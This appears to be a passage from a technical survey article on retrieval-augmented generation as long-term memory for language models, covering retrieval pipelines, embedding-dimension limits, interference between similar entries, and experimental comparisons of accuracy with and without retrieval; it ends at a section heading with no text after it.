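# Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Memory for Language Models: Accuracy, Retrieval Errors and Faithfulness

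## How retrieval gives a language model a long-term memory

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model access to text beyond what it learned in training. A program searches a collection of documents, notes or past conversations for passages related to a question, and the model receives those passages along with the question before it writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Many chatbots now use it to draw on web pages, company files or a user's earlier chats.

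A language model stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in large rounds before release, and the weights then stay fixed. Telling a model during a chat that it did a good job doesn't change them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out. Fixed weights also protect the model, according to the article, because if every conversation changed them, malicious users could easily push a model into racism, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erase some of its original training.

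Besides its weights, a model has its context window, the text it can read at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything the user pastes in. A new session starts without the old conversation. If a user mentions a shellfish allergy in March and opens a new chat in October to plan a dinner, the allergy is in neither the weights nor the window, so something outside the model has to store it.

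### Three places where information can sit

In *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of human and machine memory, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort a model's memory by whether it is held in the weights, the context window, or an external store.

The knowledge in a model's weights is called parametric knowledge. It is broad and immediately available, but it stops at the date when training ended and doesn't include private details such as a user's dinner plans. It is stored as probabilities rather than exact records, which is one reason models produce false facts fluently. The context window holds exact text, and the model can work with all of it directly. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early GPT models to millions in some recent ones. The external store, which older papers call non-parametric memory, is a searchable collection on ordinary disks. It can be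 far larger than any window, it outlasts the session, and people can inspect, correct or delete its contents.

The model can read only the small part of the store that retrieval copies into its context window. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025) report that putting a whole conversation history into the prompt took about 23,000 tokens per question, whereas retrieving the ten most relevant utterances took roughly 650.

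The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that longer context windows do not remove the need for an external store, because they still lack storage across sessions, selection from months of history, and controls over deletion and access. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that the model must reprocess every token in the window at every step, a recurring burden it calls rent, whereas a fact in a store uses computation only when a search fetches it. The claim about storage across sessions depends partly on what counts as an external store. A developer could save the whole history to disk and paste it back in each time, which works well for a short history (Terranova and colleagues treat it as a strong upper bound). But the disk is then an external store, and the developer is loading everything from it instead of selecting what to load.

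### The pipeline, followed through one example

Suppose a user wrote this in March: "I had a terrible reaction to the prawns at my cousin's wedding. The doctor says never again." In October the user asks, "Can you plan a birthday dinner for six on Saturday?" A good answer leaves out prawns. Producing that answer depends on a series of steps, most of which happen before the model starts writing.

The system first splits stored text into chunks, the units that the search later returns. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, while Terranova and colleagues used single utterances from a conversation. Small chunks make the search more focused but leave out the surrounding text. If a boundary falls between the user's two sentences, one chunk reads "The doctor says never again" and doesn't show what the doctor forbade. Larger chunks keep the sentences together but include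 more unrelated text.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. When the October question arrives, the system converts it too and looks for the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing the question with every one of millions of chunks is slow, so large systems use an approximate search, which may occasionally miss a close match.

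Keyword search is the older alternative. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search works well for names and product codes, but it fails on the birthday question because "birthday dinner for six" and "terrible reaction to the prawns" share no distinctive words. Vector search has a better chance because both texts concern food, though a cheerful June message about somebody else's birthday dinner may well be a closer match. Many systems combine the two methods, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms. Some systems let the language model write the search query. A query such as "food allergies" would probably find the March message, if the model writes one.

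The retriever then scores each candidate passage against the question, ranks the candidates, and keeps the best k. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate together and reorders the list. Terranova and colleagues tried k at 5, 10 and 20 and ran their main experiments at 10. With that setting, a March message ranked eleventh does not reach the language model.

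The system now builds the prompt, usually from some instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. This step can easily lose information that the store still has. If the user wrote in July that an allergist had cleared prawns and forbidden only crab, the model needs both messages and their dates to tell which one holds. Terranova and colleagues attached a timestamp to each utterance for this kind of reason. The speaker matters too. In *MemFail*, a test of where memory systems break, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) store a description of a fictional Yuki Tanaka, who avoids shellfish because of severe hives, and then ask whether a Noah Brooks eats it. The passage about Tanaka closely matches the words of the question but provides no evidence about Brooks.

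Last, the model generates the answer, and it may still suggest a prawn starter even when the warning is in its context. Garg and colleagues call this a reasoning failure, as distinct from a failure of the memory system. Their method for locating errors is sensible for any RAG system. A grading model checks whether the fact is in the store, whether the stored version keeps its critical details, whether it was retrieved in the top k, and whether the answer used it. The check on details matters most for systems with a constructed memory, which stores summaries, extracted facts or graphs instead of the original text. Such a system can shorten "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", and no later step can restore the word "deathly".

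### The original formulation

Lewis and colleagues described the process as a calculation with probabilities. Let x be the question, z a passage and y the answer. The retriever assigns each passage a probability p(z|x), meaning how likely that passage is to be the useful one. The generator, a language model, assigns each possible answer a probability p(y|x,z), given the question and that passage. The system multiplies the two and adds up the results over the top k passages:

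$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The subscripts η and θ stand for the trained parameters of the retriever and the generator. Suppose the question is "Can I eat the paella?" and k is 2. The retriever assigns a probability of 0.7 to the allergy message and 0.3 to an old chat about rice recipes. The generator assigns the answer "no" a probability of 0.9 given the allergy message and 0.2 given the recipe chat. The total probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

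The retriever's probabilities come from embeddings. One network turns the passage into a vector d(z), another turns the question into a vector q(x), and the score depends on their inner product:

$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built RAG-Token, which does the sum afresh for every token, so that an answer can draw on several passages:

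$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here y_i is the i-th of the answer's N tokens, and y_{1:i−1} are the tokens before it. In one example, the system writes a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage has the most influence when the system begins the title "The Sun Also Rises", and another when it begins "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, the influence of any particular passage fades because the generator can complete the title from its weights. Even in this early system, a single sentence could mix retrieved text with parametric knowledge, and a reader could not tell which parts came from which source.

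The store held 21 million passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters. The researchers trained the system only on pairs of questions and answers, without labels for the right passage. The retriever learned to give higher scores to passages that made the correct answer more probable. The researchers trained the part that embeds questions but not the part that embeds passages, since changing the latter would have meant recomputing the index repeatedly. The system set records on open-domain question answering at the time, and the researchers showed that they could update its knowledge by replacing the index.

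Most current systems drop the sum and put all k passages into one prompt, so the model answers once, with probability p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k). This needs no joint training and works with any model that accepts text. It also lets the model compare passages. In the 2020 design, each run of the generator received the question with a single passage, so it could not have compared the March and July messages about prawns. The drawback of using one prompt is that it usually leaves out the retriever's scores. A passage that barely made the list appears as ordinary text beside the best match, and the model has to determine which deserves more weight.

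The basic pipeline searches once, before the model answers, but retrieval can now happen throughout a task. *Memory in the Loop* describes agents (models that work through a task in many steps) that read from and write to a store at every step.

### Stores of documents and stores of past conversations

Retrieval serves two different purposes. In classic RAG, the store is a reference work, such as an encyclopedia, a body of law or a company's manuals. Its contents exist before any question is asked, and the system normally searches them without adding to them. Anthropic offers this for projects in its assistant Claude, where a search tool retrieves relevant parts of the files a user has uploaded.

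A store of past interactions grows as people use it, and the system itself has to write the entries. Han and colleagues argue that RAG centres on retrieval, while memory also requires deciding what to keep, when to revise it, how to settle contradictions and what to delete. A person's circumstances change faster than the facts in an encyclopedia, and often nobody mentions the change. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later gets Singapore restaurants again. The company's first memory feature, from 2024, saved notes mainly when users gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats to write and update what the system keeps.

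In Claude, the outcome of the shellfish case can depend on settings. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude uses RAG to search past chats when a user asks about an earlier conversation. It also saves separate notes on individual topics as the user chats. By default, these notes leave out sensitive subjects, including health, which may well cover allergies. If so, a user on default settings who asks for a birthday menu without mentioning an earlier chat could get one with prawns in it, even though the March conversation is still in the store. There are good privacy reasons for this default. Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that came from it, so the two records can differ.

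### Where the comparison with human memory holds

Researchers borrow the terms "short-term" and "long-term" memory from psychology, and the comparison is reasonable up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, human short-term memory holds some four to nine items for about 15 to 20 seconds, while long-term memory lasts for years and has no strict limit. In the classic multi-store model, people bring what they need from long-term memory back into short-term memory to work with it. RAG also has a limited workspace, a large archive and a step that moves information between them. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025) lists retrieval failure among the causes of human forgetting, where the memory is there but the cue that would bring it back is missing. RAG fails in a similar way when the birthday question doesn't retrieve the prawn message.

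The comparison with human memory is weaker in the details. A context window of a million tokens is far larger than the roughly seven items people can hold in short-term memory, and the errors differ in kind. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports on tests in which people and models repeated strings of digits. Under a prompt that made the models' scores more like people's overall, 87% of the models' wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models tended to reproduce the entire string with a digit or two wrong in the middle, which people seldom do. Emotion or new information can also change a person's memory when they recall it, whereas reading a passage from a store leaves the passage unchanged.

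The largest difference is that retrieval does not change the model. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) centres on this point. A model's output depends on its weights θ and its context C, and retrieval alters only C. After a thousand sessions, the weights are the same as on the first day (θ_t = θ_0). The paper compares retrieval to keeping a diary, where a written lesson is available only when the writer consults it, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can apply it anywhere. In people, sleep helps turn particular episodes into general knowledge, and most deployed assistants have no equivalent process.

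Xu and colleagues do not fault companies for choosing retrieval, which is easy to inspect and reverse. They also grant that a model with fixed weights can reason well from a retrieved note. Given the prawn message, for example, it can work out that oyster sauce is a bad idea. Whether to call the store "memory" is therefore partly a matter of taste. The practical question is what happens when the note is absent. *Cortex* (2026) measures this as the gap between a model's performance with the text supplied and its performance without it. For a private fact like the allergy, that gap is about as wide as it can be. The system can recall only what the search finds, and a failed search usually goes unnoticed because the ten passages returned look much the same whether or not the search missed a better one.

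Writing each new fact into the weights would close the gap, but it is hard to do well. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on invented facts. Models trained on bare statements mostly learned to recite them, while training on varied restatements cut the difference between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. In *Route to Remember* (2026), memory in the weights did better than retrieval on recent sessions, but retrieval did better beyond roughly twenty sessions. The weight-based system also kept answering after it had lost the facts, giving specific salaries and body weights that were never in the data. Scoring errors inflated the count of these inventions, though by the paper's estimate about four-fifths were real. With a retrieval store, a person can check whether an entry is missing.

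### Four measures

Studies of RAG report several quantities that are easy to run together. The examples below continue the story of the March message.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of questions that the system answers correctly | The menu has no shellfish in it, so it counts as correct |
| Recall at k | The share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first k retrieved | Over 100 questions, the needed message is in the top ten 80 times, so recall at 10 is 80% |
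| Faithfulness | Whether the retrieved text supports the answer and the answer is based on it | "No prawns, because your doctor ruled them out", with the March message in the prompt |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the evidence is not enough | Asked whether the user's brother eats shellfish, the assistant replies that it has no information |

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the search misses the March message and the model proposes mushroom risotto anyway, the answer is accurate by luck. If the allergist has since cleared prawns but the search returns only the March message, the answer "no prawns" is faithful to that message but out of date. Apart from lucky guesses, recall at k puts a rough ceiling on accuracy for private facts. Accuracy on public facts can exceed that ceiling because the model may already know the answer. The system of Lewis and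 colleagues got some questions right even when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Evaluating abstention needs care because a system that always declines to answer would score perfectly on unanswerable questions. Terranova and colleagues give such a question full marks if the output contains "no information available" and zero otherwise. One small Qwen model, using retrieval plus stored examples of its earlier answers, scored about 96 out of 100 on these questions. On questions that required combining several parts of a conversation, it scored about 6 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The researchers attribute such low scores to weaker models declining too often.

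## What theory says about when retrieval helps and what it can miss

A retrieved passage can supply a fact the model lacks, but it can also lead the model to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly on its own. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how often the search succeeds and how much the model has already learned.

### The break-even point

Let r be the chance that the search returns a sufficient passage, meaning one that contains what the model needs in order to answer. Let a₁ be the system's accuracy on questions where the search succeeds, and a₀ its accuracy on questions where the search fails. Every question belongs to one group or the other, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

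$$A = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

Let c be closed-book accuracy, the model's score on the same questions with no retrieved text. Retrieval helps if A is greater than c. As long as a₁ is greater than a₀, rearranging gives the search quality that retrieval needs to break even:

$$r > \frac{c-a_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

Here are two invented models that use the same search engine, with r = 0.7.

| | c | a₁ | a₀ | Break-even r | Accuracy with retrieval |
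|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Strong model | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.845 |

Retrieval raises the weak model's accuracy by 39 points but lowers the strong model's by half a point, even though the strong model is more accurate in every condition. A sufficient passage raises the strong model's accuracy by only 10 points, while a failed search lowers it by 25. Searches fail on 30% of questions, which is just often enough to cancel the gain. Either a better search engine or a model that is better at ignoring useless passages would fix this. If a₀ rose to 0.85, the break-even point would fall to zero.

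For private facts, such as a user's allergy, c and a₀ are both close to zero. Accuracy is then roughly r × a₁, and almost any search is better than none. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) apply a similar approximation to retrieval in general. In their formula, the chance of failure is at least 1 minus the product of two probabilities: that the search returns the right document, and that the model attends to it. This assumes a₀ is zero. By this formula, the strong model above would fail at least 30% of the time, but it fails 15.5% of the time because it answers many questions from its weights when the search misses the right document.

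The strong model's 25-point loss in the break-even formula may overstate the damage from useless passages, because it compares a₀, which covers only the questions that the search missed, with c, which covers all of them. Questions that retrieval misses may also be harder closed-book, since an obscure subject tends to have few documents in the store and few in the training data. Suppose the strong model's closed-book accuracy is 0.94 on questions where the search succeeds and 0.64 where it fails, which still averages 0.85. Then useless passages lower its accuracy from 0.64 to 0.60, a loss of 4 points, and good passages add 1 point. The total with retrieval remains 0.845, so retrieval still slightly lowers overall accuracy, but useless passages do much less damage than the 25-point loss suggests. It is also risky to use the formula to forecast the effect of a better search engine, because the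 additional questions it handles would probably be harder, and a₁ and a₀ would both change.

### Sets of documents that one vector cannot retrieve

Geometry is one limit on r. Some questions need two passages, such as the March message about prawns and the July message in which the allergist cleared them. Most vector search represents each text with a single embedding, so the question's embedding has to be closer to the embeddings of both messages than to any other in the store.

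When embeddings have too few dimensions, some sets of documents can't be retrieved together by any query. Suppose each embedding were just one number, three documents lay at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the search returned the two documents nearest the query. No query would return documents 1 and 3, because document 2 is always closer to the query than at least one of them. A second dimension solves the problem for three documents, because they can sit at the corners of a triangle. But with four documents at the corners of a square, no query has two opposite corners as its nearest pair. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) credits the general result to Killingback and colleagues. Once the number of documents exceeds the number of dimensions plus one, there are some sets of documents that no query can separate from the rest.

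Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, put numbers on the problem. They assume that all embeddings have length 1 and that every set of k documents, out of n in the store, is the right answer to some query. They also require a safety margin γ, so that each right document outscores each wrong one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

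$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares volumes. Each set of k documents needs its own query vector, and the margin forces the vectors for any two different sets to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume limits how many there can be. With few dimensions, there isn't room for a separate query vector for every set.

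Embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return any possible pair from a million documents, and at least 3,296 to return any possible set of 1,000. Both figures assume a score gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard. The largest research embeddings have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the margin, which is the amount by which a right document must outscore a wrong one. If any margin will do, however small, then 2k + 1 dimensions (five for pairs) are enough for a store of any size, as Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, likewise find that the dimension needed grows with k and does not depend on the number of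 documents. However, the guaranteed score gaps in such a construction are tiny, so a slight rewording could reverse the ranking. Bangachev and colleagues also find that the widest possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), which grows slowly with the number of documents, n.

A typical RAG system retrieves perhaps ten passages. By the bound of Weller and colleagues, embeddings need at least 81 dimensions to be able to retrieve any set of ten documents from a billion. The true requirement could be several times higher, but a thousand dimensions are probably more than enough. RAG also needs less than the theorem assumes, because an answer usually requires only one or two particular passages somewhere in the top ten, and the rest can be anything. Weller and colleagues did not extend their proof to searches that may make some mistakes.

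### The LIMIT test and what it measures

To see whether real models have trouble, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT out of very plain sentences. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, such as Hawaiian pizza, and exactly two people do. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, so the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents.

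According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the single-vector model Promptriever found only 19% of the needed documents within its first 100 results, and Google's Gemini Embeddings, also a single-vector model, found about 10%. BM25, an older keyword formula, found nearly 90%. ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model that stores a small embedding for every token, found 65%.

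Keyword search avoids the bound because it in effect represents text as a vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Multi-vector search avoids it by matching each token of the question to the most similar token in the document and adding up the match scores. A question about Hawaiian pizza can match the word "pizza" directly, whereas a single embedding has to summarise dozens of likes. Neither method fully solves the problem. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a 46-document version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a single-vector Qwen3 model.

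*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that having too few dimensions cannot alone explain why single-vector models fail LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, using the answer key, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version. Real models with thousands of dimensions still found fewer than 60% of the right documents in their top two.

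Weller and colleagues also extrapolated from small optimiser runs to estimate that 4,096 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 250 million documents, a collection they judged too small for web search. This estimate probably reflects the optimiser more than a geometric limit, because five dimensions are enough in principle to handle all pairs. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the one used for the estimate.

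The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the answer key to compute a good query vector for each question. Across 20 datasets, these vectors nearly always recovered at least 95% of the right documents. Query encoders, the models that turn questions into vectors, rarely recovered more than 50%. So the document embeddings made accurate retrieval possible, but the encoders often failed to produce the query vectors it required.

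Training on similar questions did little to help. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take some reasoning to match with documents, a fine-tuned Qwen3 embedding model reached 98.2% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. On new LIMIT questions it reached 6.8%, while a fine-tuned multi-vector model reached 99.8%. However, the 95% ceiling comes from vectors computed using the correct answers, and it may be impossible for any model to work them out from a question's wording. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task in which a small network could encode every question perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn how. Their task is artificial, and it is unknown whether ordinary questions resemble it.

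Multi-vector search seems to have an advantage that longer single vectors can't always match. Earlier work had left open whether they could, as *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or orange, and cotton or linen". They proved that for some families of these queries, a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions to rank every right document above every wrong one, while a set of vectors needs to grow only polynomially. On their shopping test with 50,000 products, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones, even after both had been trained on the task.

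### Similar entries that compete

A memory store becomes harder to search as it fills up, because more entries resemble one another. For example, after a year of planning dinners with an assistant, a user has dozens of messages about food, guests and Saturdays, and only one of them mentions the prawns.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, model retrieval with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from noise. Each stored entry gets a match score for a given cue. The right entry's scores vary around an average μ_T, and its competitors' scores vary around a lower average μ_C, with the same spread σ. The distance between the averages, in units of the spread, is d′ = (μ_T − μ_C)/σ. When d′ is small, the two sets of scores overlap a lot, and a wrong entry often outscores the right one.

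The model then makes d′ fall as more facts share a cue. Psychologists call the number of such facts the fan, f:

$$d'(f) = d'_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\,\ln f$$

Each doubling of the fan lowers d′ by the same amount, and a larger α/σ means more interference. Another term lowers d′ as competitors become more numerous and more similar to the cue. Even without these penalties, having many competitors would cause errors. If each of 100 competitors independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the right entry, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

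Guo and colleagues fitted the model separately to results from people and from three retrievers, estimating the parameter values that made each set of results most likely. They showed 112 online participants sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park", with one, two or four facts per cue. After two minutes of arithmetic, the participants judged whether sentences were old or new. The researchers gave each retriever a person's name and checked whether the intended sentence came first, with up to eight facts per name.

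People had a slope α/σ of 0.41, compared with 0.67 for DPR, a single-vector retriever from 2020. Two later systems did better than DPR, with slopes of 0.53 for ColBERTv2, a multi-vector retriever, and 0.44 for HippoRAG, which searches a graph of extracted entities. Both systems' confidence intervals overlapped with the human one, so the experiment shows a clear human advantage only over DPR. People also made fewer false matches than DPR. They wrongly accepted 8.2% with dissimilar competitors and 23.1% with very similar ones, compared with 12.4% and 41.3% for DPR.

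Similar entries plausibly cause more errors for both people and retrievers, but the size of the gap between them is much less certain. People judged whole sentences, whereas the retrievers received only a name, and a name with four facts attached fits four sentences about equally well. Some of DPR's decline may therefore come from an ambiguous question. The published numbers also fit together poorly, since a slope of 0.41 implies that human d′ should fall by about 0.57 between a fan of one and a fan of four, but the reported values fall by 1.17. Guo and colleagues also did not test rerankers or more recent embedding models.

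Even a rough version of this effect could change whether retrieval helps. DPR put the right sentence first 94.1% of the time with one fact per name, 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. If r declined in the same way, the strong model in the table, which breaks even at 71%, would gain from retrieval with two competing facts and lose with four. Passing ten results to the model instead of one makes the right passage more likely to be included, but also brings in up to nine others with it.

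### Whether attention makes distraction unavoidable

Mohsin and colleagues argue that those extra passages are bound to cause trouble because of how language models process text. For each token, a model's attention mechanism computes a score s for every token in the context window that it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then mixes in information from each token according to its weight:

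$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights are computed with an exponential, which is never zero, so every token in an irrelevant passage receives some weight. Mohsin and colleagues conclude from this and related points that attention guarantees that a model is susceptible to misleading text, and that a distractor in the context window irreversibly influences the output.

Under the formula, standard attention cannot assign a weight of exactly zero, but the weight can be extremely small. A token that scores 10 below the relevant one gets about 1/22,000 as much weight. The exponential magnifies the lead of whichever passage scores higher, whether it is a distractor or the right passage.

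Their more careful result concerns length. Suppose one relevant token competes with a growing number of irrelevant ones whose scores are random. If the relevant token's score stays fixed, its share of attention shrinks towards zero as the total number of tokens, N, grows. Mohsin and colleagues also give the score that would keep its share at any chosen level p:

$$s \approx \ln N + \ln M + \ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

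M is the average of e^X, where X is an irrelevant token's score. If M is 1, a relevant token needs a score of about 6.9 to hold half of the attention among a thousand tokens, and about 13.8 among a million. The required score only doubles over that thousandfold increase in length, although Mohsin and colleagues call the requirement steep. The proof does not establish whether trained models meet it.

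Under the same formula, retrieval has an advantage over pasting in the full history. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, retrieval made the text about 35 times shorter, which lowers the required score by roughly 3.6 if the irrelevant tokens in the retrieved text are like those in the full history. They may well differ, because a retriever selects passages for their similarity to the question. Irrelevant passages that resemble the question would raise M and reduce the advantage.

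A distractor can also influence the model's answer without making it wrong. Mohsin and colleagues treat the answer as a weighted average of the answers the model would give from each passage alone. This is a simplification, because a model can compare passages, but their conclusion doesn't follow even if one accepts it. Suppose the right passage gets 90% of the weight and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, while a distractor gets 10% and gives it 0.20. The combined probability is 0.875. The distractor has lowered the probability of the correct answer, but a system that picks the most probable answer still answers correctly. To establish harm, Mohsin and colleagues would need to show that extra passages push a₁ or a₀ below some level, and the attention formula doesn't show this.

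Mohsin and colleagues cite experiments in which a single irrelevant passage cut accuracy by up to 30%. These measurements of particular models are better evidence of harm than the formula is. The same paper describes training methods that mix relevant and irrelevant passages and make models less distractible. If training can reduce the harm, then the amount of harm depends on what a model has learned as well as on the attention mechanism.

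## Tests with and without retrieval

Researchers can test directly whether retrieval helps by asking a model the same questions with and without retrieved text in the prompt. They have done this since 2020, and their results range from losses of more than ten points to gains of more than forty. Much of that spread has ordinary causes, such as a store that doesn't contain the answer or a model that could already answer correctly without retrieval.

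### The 2020 results

Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It scored 44.5% by exact match, which counts an answer only if it matches a reference answer word for word. T5-11B, a closed-book model, scored 34.5%, although it has 11 billion parameters, more than 25 times as many as the RAG system's generator. Extra training on recalling names and dates raised T5's score only to 36.6%. On another set, WebQuestions, the same training brought T5 to 44.7%, within a point of the RAG system, so the advantage of retrieval was smaller there.

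T5 and the RAG system's generator, BART, are different models, so this comparison changes more than the retrieval. The researchers also trained BART without retrieval on some tasks, which better isolates the effect of retrieval. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to do either, BART alone labelled 64.0% of claims correctly, compared with 72.5% with retrieval. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and one by RAG. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's clue more factual in 7.1%.

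The gain depended heavily on the retriever. When the researchers replaced their trained retriever with BM25, the keyword formula, the score on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, which is lower than T5's closed-book score on the test set. On FEVER, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever, probably because the claims name their subjects. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using its weights or indirect clues in the passages.

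Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the store, a copy of Wikipedia, would update the system's answers without retraining. They asked about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy was 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The 12% may be higher because a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions former presidents, while a 2016 one was written before the new leaders took office. Replacing the store clearly worked, but the system still answered about three in ten questions wrong with the right copy.

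### Obscure and popular subjects

Retrieval can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering it on some kinds of question. To test different kinds separately, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with templates such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. Ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families answered the questions with and without one retrieved paragraph.

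Larger models did better on questions about popular subjects but hardly better on questions about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right closed-book, and the strongest GPT-3 model got 19%. Retrieval helped far more than size did. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat closed-book GPT-3 when it was given paragraphs from Contriever, a vector retriever.

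Contriever raised GPT-3's score by a net 7 points. It corrected some answers but made others wrong. The table groups the questions by whether GPT-3 answered them correctly with and without retrieval. The figure in brackets is recall at 1 for each group.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% of questions (recall 83%) | 10% (recall 14%) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% (recall 88%) | 49% (recall 11%) |

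These figures give the quantities in the break-even formula. When the search found the answer, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% closed-book to 84%. When the search missed, retrieval lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%. The missed questions were therefore much harder to begin with, and a useless paragraph still made GPT-3 miss about half of the questions it would have got right. The break-even recall is about 32%. Contriever's recall was 42%, so retrieval raised accuracy overall, though on popular subjects it often made no difference or did harm.

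The researchers' remedy, Adaptive Retrieval, searches only when a subject's popularity is below a threshold. They used a development set to choose a separate threshold for each of 16 types of fact. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated every question alike. It combined Contriever with a technique in which GPT-3 writes its own background passage before answering. Skipping unnecessary searches also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by as much as half. Small models gained little from the method because they needed a search for almost every question.

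The rule suits PopQA better than it would suit most real questions, because each PopQA question names one subject with its own Wikipedia article. A request such as "plan a birthday dinner for six" has no page views to look up. Many newer systems instead let the model decide when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested this with one set of questions that every model could answer from its weights (98.5% to 99.5% correct without search) and another set beyond what the models knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the unfamiliar questions and only 1% of the familiar ones. With search, they got 83% of the unfamiliar questions right, whereas without it the models tested scored between 19% and 39%, often because they abstained. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the unfamiliar questions and gained little or nothing. Some models now choose well when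 to search, at least when the two kinds of question are this different. Questions that a model only partly knows the answer to are probably harder to judge.

### Three tests from 2026 that seem to disagree

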